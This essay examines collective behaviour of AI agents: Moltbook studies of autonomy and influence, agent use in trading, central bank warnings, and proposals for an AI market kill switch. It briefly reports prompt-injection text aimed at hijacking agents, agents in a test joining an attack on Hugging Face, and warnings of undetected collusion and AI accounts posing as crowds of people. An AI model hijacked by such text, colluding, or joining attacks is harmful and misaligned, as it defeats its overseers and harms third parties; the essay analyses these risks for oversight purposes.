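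In Moltbook's first days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to devise a private language. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909, about 12 per cent, had posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90 per cent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

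De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook and compared them with published statistics for Reddit and Twitter. Many patterns matched. A few posts and communities attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded at roughly the same pace as on the human platforms. The clearest difference was in voting. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including downvotes and the author's popularity, and don't know the cause.

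The similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people. A site that ranks posts by votes shows popular posts to more readers, who then add more votes, so attention becomes concentrated whether the readers are people or agents. Moltbook took its design from Reddit, so some of the resemblance may come from the design. Running the same agents on a site that shows posts in random order could test this.

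The agents' conversations were shallow. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments long, and bigger discussions had more direct replies to the post rather than longer chains. This analysis excludes discussions with 100 or more comments, which make up only 0.49 per cent of posts but contain about 62 per cent of all comments. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the busiest discussions, where one would look for a runaway chain of reactions.

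Moltbook's schedule also makes it a poor model of failures that happen within minutes. If agents wake every four hours at different times, only about one in 24 wakes during any ten minutes, and the rest can't see a false post until later. The trading agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation checked the market every four minutes, so all of them could react to a headline within four minutes, when fewer than a twentieth of Moltbook's agents would have seen it.

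### How much people steered the agents

Owners can tell their agents what to post at any time, and for a time a security hole let anyone post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days.

The method relies on timing, because an agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular times. For each account, Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

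By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts were autonomous, people had influenced 54.8 per cent, and the rest were unclear. The other 82 per cent of all agents posted too little to classify.

The estimated share of autonomous accounts is probably too low, because an agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. An agent that posts on a random fifth of those occasions, without human interference, would score √(1 − 0.2), or about 0.89, over many posts, which puts it in the unclear group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three times out of four. Random skipping cannot push the long-run score above 1, so it is less likely to explain the 54.8 per cent of accounts that scored above 1, although an account with only five posts could do so by chance.

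A security breach made it possible to test whether irregular posting times indicate human influence. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, far more than in the sample as a whole. This shows that irregular accounts tended to have an attentive owner, but such an owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts. Accounts with irregular timing were also no more likely than others to post promotional or task-like content, which Li had treated as another sign of human influence. Li interprets timing and content as independent signals, but the result also means that the content did not support the inference drawn from timing.

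Li concludes that people were behind the stories that made headlines, since none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3 per cent of the classified accounts were clearly autonomous, so six drawn at random would include none of them 37 per cent of the time. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, provides better evidence. He traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

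### Agents that act alike without influencing each other

Studies of Moltbook also disagree about whether the agents affected one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, converted posts from the site's first weeks into numerical representations of their meaning and tracked how these changed. The daily average soon became almost constant, while individual posts stayed very different from each other. Agents barely responded to votes or to the agents they talked to, and no account remained influential for long.

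The stable average proves little, because the average of tens of thousands of posts would hardly move even if no agent ever read another's posts. The finding about individual agents is more informative. Ming Li and colleagues think that what an agent writes about depends on its underlying model and its owner's first instructions, and that the other agents it encounters have little effect.

Two earlier studies that Ning Li cites seem to contradict this. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of messages were duplicates of viral templates, which looks like conformity to local norms. Tunguz crawled nearly 100,000 posts and found that upvotes were extremely unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.979 (0 means equal shares and 1 means one recipient gets everything). This inequality looks like dependence on a few central accounts.

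The studies measured different things. Agents may post similar messages at one moment without having become more similar by reading each other, because one owner may run dozens of agents with the same instructions, and Moltbook gives every agent a file of suggestions about what to post. Votes can also be distributed very unequally without the same agents staying on top. If a different agent won nearly all the votes each day, inequality would be extreme every day, but no agent would be central over the month.

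The first weeks were also unusual. Ning Li found that four accounts, whose comments were timed to within a second of each other, wrote 32 per cent of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share dropped to 0.5 per cent. A study that included those accounts would therefore describe a network with powerful hubs that would not appear in data from later months.

If Ming Li and colleagues are right, the agents are alike mainly because of what they share, not because of contact with each other. A platform could then remove the most popular agents without making the rest less alike, whereas a change to the common file or to a widely used model could alter thousands of agents by the next time they ran. A hostile post might do the same. Researchers at the Simula laboratory found that 2.6 per cent of Moltbook's content contained text designed to hijack any agent that read it. The figure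 shows how often people tried this, but not how many agents followed the instructions.

The clearest sudden breakdown on the site was the 44-hour shutdown, which happened because the platform had left its database unsecured, not because of how the agents reacted to each other.

### The warning about coordinated accounts

Unlike agents on Moltbook, agents on platforms for people have a reason to hide that they are machines. Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could run many AI accounts on these platforms, answering real users and adapting to what works, and that readers would mistake the accounts for a crowd of independent people.

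Parts of this have already happened separately, in the commercial network that Anthropic described in 2025 and in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. But people designed the network's campaign and checked every comment in the Reddit experiment. In 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of AI agents running such operations at scale.

Moltbook shows that about 17,000 people can register 1.5 million agents, and that four crude accounts can flood a site before anyone stops them, but it doesn't fill that gap. Those accounts could be identified by their timing, which a careful operator would vary. The lack of detected cases is therefore only modest evidence that autonomous swarms are rare, and no evidence that they are common. The claim that they could work rests on experiments with small groups and on analogy with campaigns run by people.

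### Accounts, firms and shares of trading

The American broker Robinhood reportedly had about 150,000 agent-run accounts in September 2026. This count does not measure how much the agents trade. An owner may connect an agent and never use it, as most owners on Moltbook seem to have done, or may limit it to a few hundred dollars.

Agents can account for a tiny share of trading over a year but a large share of trading in one stock for a few minutes. Suppose each of the 150,000 accounts holds $2,000 and its agent sells everything once a month to buy something else. The agents would sell about $14 million of shares on an average trading day, spread over many companies, and hardly anyone would notice. But if 4 per cent of the accounts' money were in one small company, and a headline led the agents to sell all of it within ten minutes, they would sell $12 million of a single stock. In Wang and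 Saxena's simulated market, a sale of that size lowered the price by 2.6 per cent even without other agents to react to it.

The most detailed figures for professional firms come from a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. Of 196 respondents, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. The detailed results come from 105 firms that answered the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these firms' answers on agents. Firms could evidently report more than one level of autonomy.

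| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of respondents used, or planned to use, agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms preferred to use them for coding, internal work and messages to customers. The headline figure of 80 per cent therefore mostly covers software that advises people rather than agents that act on their own.

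A count of firms can also understate how much their agents matter. Ten respondents accounted for 62 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly important. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents were a large dealer in government bonds, it could matter more than dozens of small insurers. The published percentages don't show which firms these are or what their agents do.

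The survey's figures on suppliers are more relevant to correlated behaviour. The three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent of firms' reported relationships with such providers. For cloud computing, the top three accounted for 79 per cent, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms that share a provider may get the same new version of a model on the same day. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group of firms and officials said that suppliers often change their systems at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. They also thought that firms using different models could still have correlated failures, because speed, autonomy and shared dependencies create similar weaknesses.

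Another survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52 per cent of finance firms were already using agentic AI, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The surveys asked different firms, and "using an agent" can mean anything from a research assistant to a program that trades, so the gap between 52 and 80 per cent need not mean rapid growth or a mistake.

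None of these figures measures AI agents' share of trading. To calculate that share, a regulator would need order records that mark which orders came from AI agents, much as Nasdaq's data marked the trades of high-frequency firms. The records would also have to distinguish an agent that chooses its own trades from a fixed-rule program that carries out a person's order.

### What the central banks have said

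The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Its assessment of current risk from AI changed little between October 2025 and November 2026. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 1 April 2026 the FPC said that firms had yet to deploy agents and other advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly, CNA reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In November 2026 the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

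Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal in late June. She named cyberattacks by AI agents as her most immediate concern, ahead of trading. On trading, she said the evidence suggested that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if they drift from their original goals.

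Hall was giving similar warnings before language-model agents were in wide use. In May 2024 he said that trading agents might collude undetected or make markets more volatile, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that Hall repeated both concerns in November 2026 and added that agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

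The FPC's November assessment also covers risks outside trading. Business Quarter reports that agents managing people's money could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. For example, a saver who reads a worrying story about a bank may wait until the weekend to act, but an agent could move the money the same minute. In the fund simulation for the European Central Bank, language models given no common signal did not all withdraw together, but a widely reported story about one bank would give agents such a signal.

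The FPC also said that such pressures could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the behaviour of groups of agents. In July 2026, for example, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

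In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called for tighter safeguards on AI agents, which it said posed a distinct challenge to human oversight. It has since set out 12 practices for responsible adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident handling. Such practices can prevent another failure like Knight Capital's, where one firm's software failed and nobody acted on the warnings. They are less suited to a sell-off among well-run firms, because a firm that tests its own agent can't see how many others would sell on the same news.

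Officials base their statements about present use and about dependence on a few suppliers on data, mainly what firms report about themselves. Their warnings about herding, collusion and vanishing liquidity are conditional. They base these warnings on simulations and on analogy with earlier trading programs, since no official has pointed to a market break that AI agents caused. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. One project, Logos, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

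In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for a different danger, that AI agents may learn to predict people while people cannot understand the agents, even in principle. Prices would then become harder to interpret. If he is right, announcing sales in advance would no longer clear up the kind of confusion that Gennotte and Leland described, because nobody could express the agent's reasons in terms that other traders understood. He offers no measurements to support this, and an agent's orders may be predictable even when its reasoning is not.

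### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She compared them to circuit breakers or kill switches and suggested exploring the idea in simulations. Three months later the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

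The main argument for a switch is speed. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, and nobody could phone hundreds of firms during a four-minute crash. Even a very short pause can coincide with a recovery, as the five-second halt in the Flash Crash did.

Exchanges already stop everyone from trading when prices move too far, so a new switch would have to do something else. If it is meant for faulty AI models, someone must establish within seconds that a model is at fault. American regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct the afternoon of the Flash Crash. Halts triggered by price are appealing largely because they need no diagnosis. Diagnosis would be even harder in a crash involving agents that work as intended, a possibility the FPC raises, because there may be no faulty model to find.

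A switch could instead stop only the AI agents and let everyone else trade. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this worked better than pausing the whole market, but the remaining traders knew what the share was worth and never stopped buying. If agents were the main buyers in a real market, freezing them would remove the buyers along with the sellers. An agent frozen halfway through a hedged trade might also be stuck with one side of it. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and some firms would have a reason to disguise theirs.

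A switch also has to cover enough of the market. The staggered halts of August 2015 made related funds harder to price, and a switch that worked in London but not in New York could do the same to shares that trade in both cities. If traders can see that a halt is close, some will sell early to avoid being trapped, which brings the halt closer. A central switch would also be an attractive target for cyberattacks, which are Breeden's most immediate concern.

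*Agents of Change, Indeed*, an opinion piece on the blog rationals, argues that the Bank's own tests of firms' cyber defences still find basic weaknesses, such as poor password management, and that these are more urgent than an emergency brake. Firms could work on both, but the brake would not stop an attacker who takes control of an agent and trades slowly enough not to trigger it.

Some alternatives operate at a smaller scale. Members of the Bank's advisory group suggested that firms build predefined circuit breakers into their riskiest AI systems. A firm knows which orders come from its agents and can stop them without closing a market, but it bears the cost if its competitors don't stop too. Brunnermeier proposes separate market segments, so that people could keep trading if the agents' segment failed. This human fallback would need dealers with enough money and recent practice to take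 over at once, and somebody would have to pay them during the years when agents were cheaper.
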